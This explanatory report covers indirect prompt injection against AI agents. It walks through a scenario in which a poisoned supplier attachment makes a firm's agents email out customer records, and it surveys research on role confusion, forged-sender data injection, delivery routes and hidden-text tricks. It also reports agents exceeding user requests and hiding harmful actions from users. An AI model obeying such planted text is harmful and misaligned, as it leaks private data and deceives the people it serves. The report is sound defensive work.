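# How malicious documents and web pages can make AI agents email out private data

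## Who is attacking whom, and what does the attacker control?

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The attacker puts text in an email, a document or a web page that the software will later read, and words it so that the model acts on it as an instruction. If the same software can look up private data and send messages, the attacker can use it to send that data out without logging in to the victim's systems. Security engineers call this last step exfiltration, which means moving private data to where the attacker can read it.

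People who build and defend AI agents take the threat seriously. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked companies and researchers what threatens these systems in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The Technology Policy Institute's review of the replies, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), identified indirect prompt injection as the consensus top threat. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues also found wide agreement that security worries are holding back adoption, in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026).

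### Agents, tools and context

The software developer Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an AI agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is a function the model can call, such as reading mail, sending mail, fetching a web page, querying a database or running code. The model itself only produces text. When that text is a tool call, ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces more text, and the loop repeats until it gives a final answer. For example, if a user asks for a summary of the newest email, the agent calls the mail tool, receives the text of the email, and then writes the summary.

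A model's context is all the input it has at a given step, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the record of earlier steps and the results of tool calls. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a NIST technical blog post from January 2025, attributes the attack to the fact that current agents generally have to combine trusted instructions and outside data in a single input. Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that tool results usually come back without any mark of how far to trust them. A stranger's sentence can therefore appear a few lines below the user's request, and models do not reliably tell the two apart.

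In a multi-agent system, agents with different tools pass messages to one another to finish a task. One agent, the orchestrator, divides the task among sub-agents, which each do one kind of work, and combines their answers. A sub-agent gets its goal from another model and may never see the user's own words. In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw on the AI company Perplexity's experience of running such systems. They note that sub-agents often work with partial context and exchange results through shared files or memory. One agent can then trigger an action by another without a clear chain of authorization.

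### A firm's assistant and a supplier's attachment

Suppose a wholesale firm runs an assistant made of six agents, and each sub-agent holds one tool.

| Agent | What it can do | What passes through it |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Delegate to the other five and reply to the user | The user's request and the other agents' answers |
| Inbox agent | Read incoming mail and attachments | Text that anyone with the firm's address can send |
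| Web agent | Fetch web pages | Text that any site owner can publish |
| Database agent | Look up records in the customer database | Names, contact details, orders and contracts |
| Code agent | Run short programs on files it receives | Spreadsheets and other files |
| Mail agent | Send mail from the firm's address to any recipient | Outgoing messages |

A sales manager asks the assistant to summarize the morning's new mail. One message, apparently from a supplier, has a price list attached. The price list contains an injection, which is text that an attacker plants in content an agent will read. This injection is an instruction to look up customer records and email them to an outside address. The attacker may be the supplier, someone who took over the supplier's mailbox, or a stranger posing as the supplier.

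If the attack works, the inbox agent reads the attachment and passes on the planted instruction with its summary. The orchestrator then gets the records from the database agent and passes them to the mail agent, which sends them. The manager receives a summary of the mail and perhaps no sign of anything else. The request required neither the database nor outgoing mail. This is a zero-click attack, meaning the victim only uses the assistant as usual and need not open, click or approve anything.

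The firm could also have given all five tools to a single agent. The injection would then enter the context of the same agent that can open the database and send mail.

### What the attacker controls

The attacker in this threat model is an outsider whose only power is to write some of the content that the agents will read. The user is honest and types a harmless request. The models come from a legitimate developer, the tools work as intended, and the attacker cannot edit the standing instructions. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes essentially these assumptions for Google's Gemini models. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) adopts them for a fictitious banking agent and states that the user does not paste in text from untrusted sources.

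Untrusted content is any text, image or file that someone other than the user or the operator could have written. The supplier's price list is untrusted even in weeks when it contains only prices, because the assistant cannot tell which weeks those are. An injection's delivery route is the path by which it reaches the agent's context, which here is an attachment.

Li and colleagues call attackers of this kind external content providers, a class that includes anyone who runs a web page, sends an email or posts a review. The other four classes they list are component suppliers, network attackers, insiders, and people with access to the user's device. External content providers have the weakest position of the five, since they don't need an account, a stolen password or a conventional flaw in the firm's software.

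Criminals already work from this position. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security firm Barracuda had analysed a phishing email with a password-protected attachment for the human recipient and hidden text for the recipient's AI assistant. The hidden text could make the assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not give the size of the campaign. In July, another security firm, Zscaler, had found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026). The attackers in both cases wanted clicks or money, so although the cases are good evidence that real attackers plant injections, we can infer little from them about how often anyone steals stored records this way.

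Several other threats can end in the same leak and need separating from this one:

- In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and deliberately types the malicious input, usually to get past the model's safety rules.
- With a malicious tool or plug-in, the attacker supplies a working part of the system, such as a tool server that hides instructions in its own tool descriptions.
- With poisoned model weights, the attacker has tampered with the model's training, so the harmful behaviour is already in the model before it reads any email.
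- An agent can also leak by mistake with no attacker involved, through a model error, a bad configuration or a bug.

A firm can face more than one of these at once. Even if the user is honest and the tools and model are sound, the supplier's attachment is still a risk, though the attack then depends entirely on the outside text.

### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows

The assets are any data that the agents may read for their user but the attacker is not allowed to have. In the wholesale firm, these include the customer database, the rest of the inbox, files left in a shared workspace, and passwords or access keys that appear in tool results. To get this data out, the attacker needs an outbound channel, which is any tool or product feature through which data can leave. Sending email is the most obvious channel, but requesting a web address or loading an image can also carry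 data out. The attacker's goal is to breach confidentiality, which usually requires breaching integrity first, because the agent has to do something its user never asked for.

Shi and colleagues give the attack a compact mathematical form. Slightly simplified, the model's output at the decisive step is

y = M(u, d, a)

where M is the model, u the user's request, d the private data and a the injection, all present in the same context. A scoring function A(y, d) equals 1 if the output contains the tool call the attacker wants, with the private data in it and in the correct format, and 0 otherwise. The attacker looks for the injection a that maximises the expected score

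E[A(M(u, d, a), d)]

over the requests and the private data that the agent is likely to meet. The expectation matters because the attacker writes the injection before seeing either. One text has to work for whatever happens to be in the inbox that morning.

The attacker doesn't have the victim's data, so they can't compute that average and approximate it instead. In the procedure Shi and colleagues describe, the attacker invents N pairs of private data and user conversations, tries an injection on all of them, and revises it to lower its failure rate. A "blackbox" attacker sees only the model's outputs. A "graybox" attacker can also get or estimate the model's output probabilities, which lets them measure more precisely whether a revision helped.

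The supplier's attachment poses a harder problem for the attacker than the formula does. Shi and colleagues assume that the private data is already in the model's context, either from the same retrieval or from earlier in the conversation. In their example, a user regularly asks for a summary of unread mail, and the injection makes the agent forward those emails. The customer records, by contrast, are in a database that the inbox agent cannot open, so the attacker has to get one agent to fetch them and another to send them.

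The attacker probably needs to know only that the firm uses an assistant that reads mail, and roughly what such assistants can do. Shi and colleagues assume the attacker knows the user's typical request and some of the tool calls likely to follow, but not the private data. Alizadeh and colleagues assume more knowledge, including knowledge of the retrieval system that they concede is not typical of products in use. Their standard injection addresses the model by name and poses as a message from the user, whom it also names.

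Some evidence suggests that an attacker doesn't need to tailor an attack to its setting. NIST staff, working with the UK AI Security Institute, wrote attacks against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, in a simulated office. The same attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and Slack settings they weren't designed for. An attacker who can send one email can generally send many, and repeated attempts help. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

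Researchers report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal, but they define the goal differently. NIST counts a success when the agent completes the malicious task. Shi and colleagues require the right tool call with the private data in it, and they test the model alone, without the finished product's other safeguards. Alizadeh and colleagues count a leak of any sensitive item. That choice matters for their results, because when the injection asked for a password and one other personal detail, most of the models they tested could leak the other detail and still withhold the password. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 4 disclosed the password, in 18.75% and 12.5% of cases. For the wholesale firm, the looser definition is more sensible, since sending even one customer's contract to a stranger is a breach.

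### The confused deputy and the naming of the attack

The underlying mistake is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from the computing company Tymshare. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to its home directory so that it could keep usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive its debugging output. One user gave the name of the firm's billing file, which was in that directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file.

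Every line of the compiler was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy attributed the problem to "authority stemming from two sources". The compiler got some authority from its home directory and some from the user who ran it, and could not keep them apart. A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. A user could then pass the compiler only files that the user had a right to change.

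The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and at first the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) recognized that the attacker doesn't have to be present, and named this form "indirect prompt injection". They built a mock assistant with tools to search, open web addresses, read and send email, read an address book and store notes. The tools returned prepared content and didn't touch any real system. In one demonstration, text planted in an incoming email led the assistant to look through the address book and forward that text to other people, the way a computer worm spreads.

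Greshake and colleagues also attacked a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, through text hidden in a web page. The chatbot got a test user to give a name, then offered a link containing a code based on that name. The hidden text set only the goal, and the model worked out how to persuade the user. They described the theft covered in this report as a possible automated attack, using an assistant that can read email, access personal data and send email. Their evidence consisted of working demonstrations, without success rates.

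In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, connects prompt injection to the confused deputy problem. A classical confused deputy can be fixed, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable" because it only predicts the next piece of text and makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data. Li and colleagues add that in a multi-agent system the deputy may be a second agent, which takes its orders from a first agent that the attacker has already misled. The wholesale firm's mail agent is in that position, since the request to send a message comes from the orchestrator, as do all its legitimate requests.

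## How does text in a document turn into an email the agent sends?

The theft takes several ordinary steps, and if any one of them fails, the attack usually fails too. The steps are easiest to follow in the version of the wholesale firm's assistant where a single agent has all five tools, because everything happens in one context. With six agents the steps are much the same, except that some of the text has to pass between agents as messages.

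### From the request to the reply

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write the agent's context at step t as

H_t = (T_u, A_1 … A_(t−1), O_1 … O_(t−1))

where T_u is the user's task, each A is an earlier action by the agent, and each O is an observation, meaning the results its tools returned. The model chooses its next action from H_t, so the attacker has to plant text in an observation that makes a different action likely.

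In the running example, the context starts with the developer's instructions, the list of tools and the sales manager's request to summarize the morning's mail. The agent calls the mail tool, finds that the supplier's message has a price list attached, and calls the tool again to open it. The attacker needs the agent to make this second call and the tool to extract the planted text from the file. A request to summarize all new mail makes the second call likely. If the manager had asked about one customer, the agent would have searched the inbox for that customer's name, and the attacker's message would have had to appear in the results.

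The text of the price list, including the injection, then enters the model's context. Some products filter incoming text, so the injection may also have to be worded to get past the filter. No harm has happened yet. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of an injection from a successful attack, because the model can carry on with the summary even with the injection in its context.

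Once the model has read the mail, the attacker needs it to treat a sentence in a price list as a task and call the database tool instead of just writing the summary. The attacker doesn't know how the firm organizes its records, so the injection has to describe the data in general terms and leave the model to write the query. If the query works, the model's context then contains both the customer records and the injection.

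The model must then stay on the planted task for at least one more step. It fills in a call to the mail tool, with the attacker's address as the recipient and the records as the content. One wrong letter in the address can make the theft fail. If the call is valid, the software sends the message, because the agent has permission to send mail. The model then goes back to the manager's request and writes the summary.

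Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, counted how many attacks survived each of these steps. They ran a public contest in which people wrote emails to a simulated assistant that could send mail. The assistant ran on Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini, two models from 2024. At most levels, contestants had to make the assistant send a fixed word to a fixed address. At the hardest level, they had to make it send a profit forecast from another email. The first phase drew about 371,000 submissions, and the attacker's email reached the model in 362,000 of them, partly because two of the four levels always gave the model that email. The organizers recorded what the model did with an email even when a defence had flagged it.

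| Stage reached | Emails the defences missed | Emails the defences caught |
|---|---|---|
| Email in the model's context | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Model called the send tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Recipient was correct | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Content was also correct | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Fewer than 1% of the contest submissions succeeded from start to finish. Attempts failed most often when the model decided whether to send an email. Only 4% of the emails that escaped detection led to a send call, compared with about 19% of those that the defences caught. Wording that gets past a filter therefore seems less likely to make the model send an email. The overall success rate understates what a determined attacker can do because it includes all of the contestants' trial and error, and there was no penalty for failed attempts.

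*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with 41 scenarios. In most of them, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and an injection in a marketing email gets the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

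Attacks often failed to stay concealed. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, its reply also passed the concealment check about 53% of the time, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the figure was about 24%. Unlike whoever wrote the price list, the contestants could see the conversation and knew the exact tool call they needed. However, the sales manager is not a trained judge and may be easier to fool. Most agent products keep a log of tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

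### Why the model does not keep instructions apart from data

A language model reads its context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers divide the sequence with role tags, which label text as the developer's instructions, the user's message, the model's reasoning, its reply or the output of a tool. They also train models to give these roles different authority, a ranking known as the instruction hierarchy. The developer's instructions should outrank the user's, and the model should treat tool output as information, not as instructions.

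The price list arrives under the tool tag, so in principle the model can tell that the text didn't come from the user. But the tag is only more input to the same network. No separate mechanism stops the text under the tag from influencing the next action, and developers couldn't simply add one, because an agent that ignored its tool results would be useless.

Models also differ in how much weight they give role labels. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models contradictory formatting instructions, one from the developer and one from the user, and compared the outcome with a version that put both in the user's message. Three models gave the developer's instruction extra weight because of its label. The label had almost no effect on two others, and the remaining three followed the developer's instruction less often than expected from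 the comparison. Llama 3.1 8B obeyed the developer in only 10% of conflicts. The experiment didn't involve tool output, but it shows that models can give a role label little weight.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that a model that represents instructions and data in the same mathematical space can't, on its own, be guaranteed to resist every attack. Such a model converts both into vectors, or lists of numbers, and nothing in its architecture enforces a boundary between them. Conventional computers also keep programs and data in shared memory, and engineers had to add protections at several levels to make that safe. The proof doesn't establish how often attacks succeed, and it doesn't rule out protection from controls outside the model.

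A strict boundary would also break legitimate work, because real documents are full of instructions. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a message that tells the recipient to enter a confirmation code to continue. An agent that ignored every such sentence would fail at tasks its user wants done. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. That statement is a factual claim rather than a command, so the agent would need to know whether it is true.

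They tested this with business emails that contained no typical attack wording. In one condition the user asked only for a summary, so the agent should not have replied to anyone. Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply in 54.0% of cases when the email claimed that the assistant already had authorization, and in 49.8% when it made no such claim, though some of the latter emails said that an automatic reply would be fine. The false claim therefore added little, and the larger problem was that the model went beyond its user's request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed rule can solve this, because any such rule would either reject true claims of approval along with false ones or accept both.

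### Role confusion

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) give the most detailed account of what goes wrong inside the model in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They argue that models infer who is speaking mainly from how a text sounds, and that this impression overrides the role tag. On their account, if a sentence in a web page reads like a user's request, the model gives it the authority of a user.

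To test whether role tags determine which role a model internally assigns to text, Ye and colleagues built role probes. These are simple classifiers that estimate the role the model assigns to each token from its internal activations, the numbers the network computes for that token. The researchers trained the probes on ordinary web text, wrapping the same passages in each of five role tags. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' messages as tool output. If the tags determined the internal role, the probes should have classified these messages as tool output. Instead, across four open models, the probes gave "user" an average probability of 76% to 88% and "tool" an average of no more than 20%.

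The next experiment linked this measurement to stolen data. Ye and colleagues placed the same command to send out a file in 212 different wrappings. Some labeled the text as coming from the user, and others imitated the formatting of a chat. An agent then read them in web pages it had to summarize. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the probes gave the command the lowest "user" score and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. The command never changed, so its content can't explain the difference. The wrappings may have affected the agent in other ways, but the score still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the role declared in each wrapping.

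Planted text also worked when it imitated the model's own reasoning. In another test, an agent with command-line access and a local file of secrets had to summarize a web page. A planted command made to look like the user's succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts on most models, and in 26% on gpt-oss-20b. Adding forged reasoning in the style of the model's own raised success to between 56% and 70%. In separate chat tests with harmful requests, rewording the forged reasoning in a different style while keeping its argument cut success from 61% to 10%, but replacing a plausible argument with an absurd one made almost no difference.

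This means that the attacker who wrote the price list probably gains more from sounding like the sales manager than from giving a good reason. Similarly, the injection that Alizadeh and colleagues used against their banking agent posed as a message from a named user. *The Framing Gap* (2026) also attributes such leaks to confusion between instructions and data, rather than to attackers overcoming the model's safety training. A model that would refuse to help a thief may still send the records if it mistakes the thief's request for its user's.

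Role confusion is probably not the whole explanation. Yu, Xing and colleagues found in *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) that smaller models do represent the difference between instructions and data. They placed the same command in messages that asked the model either to execute it or to summarize it as a note, and varied the quotation marks so that formatting gave no clue. Probes on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B told the two cases apart with a score of about 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

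The models do not always act on this distinction between instructions and data. In Qwen, Yu and colleagues replaced the part of the internal state along the instruction–data direction with the same part from another prompt. In layers 8 to 16, the swap never changed which tool the model chose, although a probe could already read the distinction there. In layers 18 to 22, the swap changed 82% to 98% of the choices. A model can therefore represent a text as data before that information has much influence on its next action.

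The two studies' findings are compatible because Ye and colleagues tested text whose style contradicted its tag, while the later probe experiment used undisguised commands. Both studies examined the internals of open models with up to about 120 billion parameters, so it is still unknown whether the same mechanism operates in the largest commercial models.

### Added calls and altered calls

A misled agent can go wrong in two ways, which He and colleagues call control-flow and data-flow attacks. They represent a tool call as (f, args), where f is the function and args are the values the model fills in, such as a recipient and a message.

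In a control-flow attack, the agent calls a tool that the task didn't need. The theft from the wholesale firm is of this kind, since summarizing mail doesn't require reading the customer database or sending email. In a data-flow attack, the agent calls a tool the task does need, but the attacker has influenced the values passed to it. Suppose the manager asks the agent to email a customer's contract to the firm's outside accountant and to take the address from the morning's mail. A line planted in that mail gives the attacker's address as the accountant's. The agent reads the mail, finds the contract and sends one email, as the manager asked, but the email goes to the attacker.

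Altered calls are harder to block. The firm can stop the theft during the summary by giving the agent the send tool only for tasks that need it, but the contract task does need it. Comparing the agent's steps with a plan made in advance doesn't help either if the plan leaves the address open, because the steps still match. A checker would have to know the accountant's real address, and the agent was searching the inbox because the manager hadn't supplied it.

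The attacker may not need to give the agent an instruction. *SPA* (2026) points out that an agent can follow the user's intended sequence of actions and still send a message or a bank transfer to a destination the attacker supplied. The false address looks like any other fact in an email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that separating instructions from data is unlikely to solve the whole problem, because hostile data can still reach the arguments of a tool call.

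Sometimes the user lets the document decide what the agent does. If a manager tells the agent to complete the to-do list in a shared file, anyone who can edit the file can add an item, and the agent follows the manager's instruction by carrying it out. AttriGuard, a defence by He et al. that checks what prompted each tool call, does not try to prevent this. It does cover cases where the user delegates only part of the decision. If a user tells the agent to email Alice when a web page is in English and Bob otherwise, the page's language can determine which of them gets the email, but text on the page that makes the agent email Carol counts as an attack.

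### Agent data injection

In the contract example, the agent might have noticed that the new address came from an unknown supplier. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can remove that clue. Instead of writing the planted text as a command, the attacker disguises it as trusted data, such as the name of an email's sender.

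A tool result usually mixes the two kinds of data. When the mail tool returns a message, the mail service supplies the sender's address, while the sender writes the subject and the body. Choi and colleagues call the first kind trusted data, D_T, and the second untrusted data, D_U. If I stands for the instructions and a for the injection, a successful command injection has roughly this effect on the model M:

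M(I, D_T, D_U + a) ≈ M(I + a, D_T, D_U)

The attacker put a in the untrusted data, but the model responds as if it were part of the instructions. In agent data injection, the model responds as if a were part of the trusted data:

M(I, D_T, D_U + a) ≈ M(I, D_T + a, D_U)

The technique exploits delimiters, the quotation marks, brackets and similar characters that separate one field from the next. The attacker writes an email whose body imitates the end of one message and the start of another, with a colleague's address as the sender of the second. An ordinary program would process this as one email, but a language model may treat it as two. The imitation doesn't have to be exact. With GPT-5.2 and JSON, a common format for tool results, several kinds of incorrect delimiter worked in 36% to 43% of cases. The attacker does need to know which format the agent uses, but can often find out by running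 the same product.

The attack also worked on real products. When Choi and colleagues connected ChatGPT and Claude to email and asked who had sent a message, both named the forged sender. At the wholesale firm, a stranger could use the attack to make a message giving the accountant's "new address" appear to come from the accountant.

The researchers first tested models alone, using 157 test cases with calendars, emails, shared files, web pages and other tool results. The six models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, accepted the planted data in 31% to 43% of the JSON cases and 33% to 100% of the web-page cases. The researchers then tested a GPT-5.2 agent in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, Slack, banking and travel planning. Of the 108 data injections, 49.1% succeeded, compared with 0.2% of the benchmark's 935 existing command injections.

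That gap probably exaggerates the difference between the two methods. The command injections were already public and rely on fixed templates, so developers have had time to train against them, while the data injections were new. An attack could also succeed in this test by causing a wrong final answer rather than a leak.

A filter called Prompt Guard 2, which looks for planted commands, caught 326 of the 935 command injections and none of the 108 data injections. A second defence used a language model to check whether the agent's actions matched the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 data injections and gave the right reason for only one of the 14 it flagged. The filter missed the data injections because they contain no command to find, and the second defence missed most of them because the agent is still doing the task its user set. A defence against data injection has to establish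 who supplied each value the agent relies on.

Asking the user to approve each action may not help either. In a test with the programming agent Claude Code, a forged comment made it appear that a software project's maintainer had recommended installing a malicious package. The agent repeated this false claim when it asked the user for approval. Of the defences Choi and colleagues tried, only the strict version of a system that tracks where data came from stopped all 108 attacks. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

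## By which routes does the malicious text reach the agent?

If the wholesale firm also connects its assistant to a calendar and a shared drive, an outsider's text can arrive in the body of an email, in an attachment, on a web page, in a calendar invitation, in a shared document, or in a database record created from a web form. The route determines who can attack and whether they can choose their victim. It also affects whether the system can track who supplied a value, because that information must arrive with the value, and some routes preserve more of it than others.

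### Email bodies and attachments

An attacker can put the malicious text in the body of an email, which takes only the firm's address and a message that gets past the mail filters. The agent reads the message when the user asks for a summary of new mail, or when it searches the inbox for something the message mentions, so the victim doesn't have to open anything. Attacks using EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that researchers disclosed in 2025, began with an email of this kind.

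Mail filters check the sender's reputation, the links and the wording, and an attacker can get past several of these checks at once. The phishing email that Barracuda analysed in October had the same mailbox in its "From" and "To" fields, so it looked like internal correspondence. According to Mascellino, it came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it pass filters that rely on reputation.

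Email probably keeps a better record of where text came from than the other routes do. The mail service records the sending address and can check whether the sending server was authorized to use it, and the mail tool can pass both facts to the agent in separate fields. But these facts identify the account, not the person using it, so they don't help if the attacker has taken over the supplier's mailbox. They also don't cover earlier messages quoted in the body, which anyone can invent, including the names and dates. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, September 2026) describes an attack of this kind on an AI summarizer.

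An attacker needs no more access to send an attachment than to put text in an email body, but the agent has to open the file, and software has to convert it into a form the model can read. For a Word document or a PDF, this usually means extracting the text. An image either goes through a text-recognition program first or is given directly to the model.

*Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, by Park at the security firm Trend Micro, showed that Word documents and images can both carry an injection. ChatGPT read hidden text in a Word document, and GPT-4o extracted text from an image that looked blank. In another test, a Word document caused ChatGPT to run code that extracted the document's contents, after the tester had switched on code execution, which was off by default. Trend Micro's experimental agent, Pandora, ran code from a file disguised as a CV and sent sensitive data to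 an outside server.

These tests show that the route can work when the attacker has some help. Park describes the image attack as zero-click, but someone first had to upload the image, and Pandora ran the code only after a specially written user query. An agent that opens mail attachments by itself would remove the upload step, but something would still have to make it act on what it found.

Processing an attachment can stop an injection or disguise it. The extraction software may miss the planted instruction because it skips hidden text, comments or pictures, or cuts a long file short. If another model then summarizes the file, it may leave out the instruction as irrelevant to prices. In either case the attack fails by accident. But the same steps also remove warning signs. White lettering becomes ordinary text, and the file's author and the supplier's address may be lost. An injection that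 survives can therefore look more legitimate to the next model than it did in the original file.

Password-protected attachments create a blind spot for traditional mail security, according to the Barracuda research that Mascellino summarizes. The email in that research gave the password in the message body. If an agent used that password to open the file, it would read text that the mail filter could not scan.

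### Web pages and the choice of victim

To reach an agent through the web, an attacker has to publish a page or add text to someone else's. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the public web for injections and found that 78.4% were in the site's own content, 20.1% were in third-party content on hosting platforms, and 1.4% came from user interactions. Most people who have planted injections on the web so far appear to control the site, although an attacker could also use a comment or a review.

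An agent reaches a malicious web page through a search or a link. With a search, the page has to rank well enough for the agent to choose it, and the attacker can't tell whose agent will visit. The attacker can narrow the audience by writing about a product that only wholesale buyers look up, but still doesn't know what data the agent can read or whether it can send email. The injection therefore has to work in a much wider range of situations than one emailed to a known firm.

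Email lets the attacker choose a victim and do some research first. The attacker can name a real supplier, copy its style and time the message for the end of the month. An attacker can also combine the two routes by emailing the victim a link to a prepared page, but an agent that only has to summarize the email may not follow the link.

An attacker who relies on searches can wait for an agent to find the page. Khodayari and colleagues looked up archived copies of the pages on which they had found injections in October 2025, and about 66% of the copies from a year earlier already had one. The attacker can also change a page after a security scanner has approved it, or show the injection only to AI agents and a harmless version to everyone else, so that a person who checked the page in a browser would find nothing wrong.

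Malicious text on a web page does not pass through the mail filter. The remaining obstacles are the search engine's ranking, lists of known malicious sites, moderation on the host site, and any filter the agent's developer has added. The web address reliably identifies the site that served the page, but is little help in identifying who wrote a particular paragraph. When a tool reduces a page to plain text, a stranger's review can appear directly after the shop's own product description.

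### Calendars, shared documents and database records

An attacker who sends a calendar invitation writes its title, location and description, and needs only the victim's address to send it. Depending on the settings, some calendars add an invitation before the recipient accepts it, so the assistant may read the attacker's text when the sales manager just asks what is on today. Invitations usually travel by email, so the mail filter may stop them. If it doesn't, the text can stay in the calendar for weeks among entries from colleagues. The calendar normally stores the organizer's address, but the agent can see it only if its calendar tool returns that field.

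To use a shared document, the attacker has to get text into a place the agent searches. They may be a contractor with editing rights, share a file of their own with an employee, or send a brochure that someone saves to the firm's drive. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages that best match a request to the model's context. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* includes shared drives among the places where an attacker can plant text for such a search to find.

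The main protection for a firm's drive is access control, the rules about who may open or edit a file. These rules stop strangers, but they don't help once an employee has saved a stranger's brochure there. The drive may keep a full editing history, but the agent receives only one passage and a file name. Being in the firm's own folder also makes the text look internal.

A database record can be even more misleading. Suppose software copies each complaint from a form on the firm's website into the customer database. An attacker can put the injection in the form's comments box without needing an account or an employee's address. Days later, a manager asks the agent how many complaints came in that week. The database tool returns the record, and the injection enters the agent's context as a result from the firm's own database. OMNI-LEAK, an experimental attack on a multi-agent system, also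 starts from a database record.

Web forms usually check for spam, overlong entries and code that could damage the database. An instruction in plain English can pass all these checks. Database designers could add a column recording that a comment came from a customer, but that helps only if the query returns the column and a later step acts on it.

In the six-agent version of the assistant, an attack by planted email starts at the inbox agent, which can't open the customer database. A planted complaint goes to the database agent instead, so the injection and the private data can appear in the same context without the agents exchanging messages. The attacker still needs a way to get the data out.

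The table compares the routes as they work in a typical office system. Products differ, especially in how their tools handle the sender's details.

| Route | What the attacker must be able to do | What makes the agent read it | Must the victim act? | Filters in the way | Provenance left after parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email body | Send a message to the victim | A request to summarize or search mail | No | Spam and phishing filters | Sender's address, but not who wrote the quoted text |
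| Attachment | Send a file to the victim | A task that leads the agent to open the file | No, if the agent opens files itself | Mail filters, except for files they cannot open | File name, and sometimes the sender |
| Web page found by search | Publish a page that ranks for the query | A search on the page's topic | No | Search ranking, lists of malicious sites | Web address, but not who wrote each part |
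| Web page reached by link | Publish a page and get its link to the agent | A task that leads the agent to follow the link | No, if the agent follows links itself | Link checks, lists of malicious sites | Web address, and perhaps who sent the link |
| Calendar invitation | Send an invitation to the victim | A question about the schedule | Depends on the calendar's settings | Usually the mail filters | Organizer's address, if the tool returns it |
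| Shared document | Edit a file, share one, or get an employee to save one | A request that matches the text | Sometimes, to accept or save the file | Access rules, malware scans | Often only the file name |
| Database record | Fill in a public form | A query that returns the record | No | Checks for spam and code | Often only the name of the database |

### What a person sees and what the model receives

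When a person opens an email or a web page, they see it with its formatting applied. An agent's tool often gives the model the underlying source instead, or text taken from it. An attacker can therefore include words that reach the model but don't appear on a person's screen.

Attackers can hide the text from people by making it tiny, matching its colour to the background or placing it behind something else. They can also put it in parts of the file that programs don't display, such as the comments that web developers leave for each other. According to Mascellino, Barracuda found that attackers often use both methods, along with invisible characters and Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits that few people can read.

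The invisible characters come from Unicode, the standard that gives every letter and symbol a number. It includes a little-used block that duplicates the ordinary keyboard characters. Microsoft (2026) explains that most fonts and programs don't display the duplicates, but a language model can decode them if it receives the raw text. Security researchers call hiding text this way ASCII smuggling.

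Malicious text can also arrive inside an image. A model may be able to read lettering too faint for a person to notice, as in Park's test with the blank-looking image. Because the lettering is part of the picture, a filter that checks only the text of a message would miss it.

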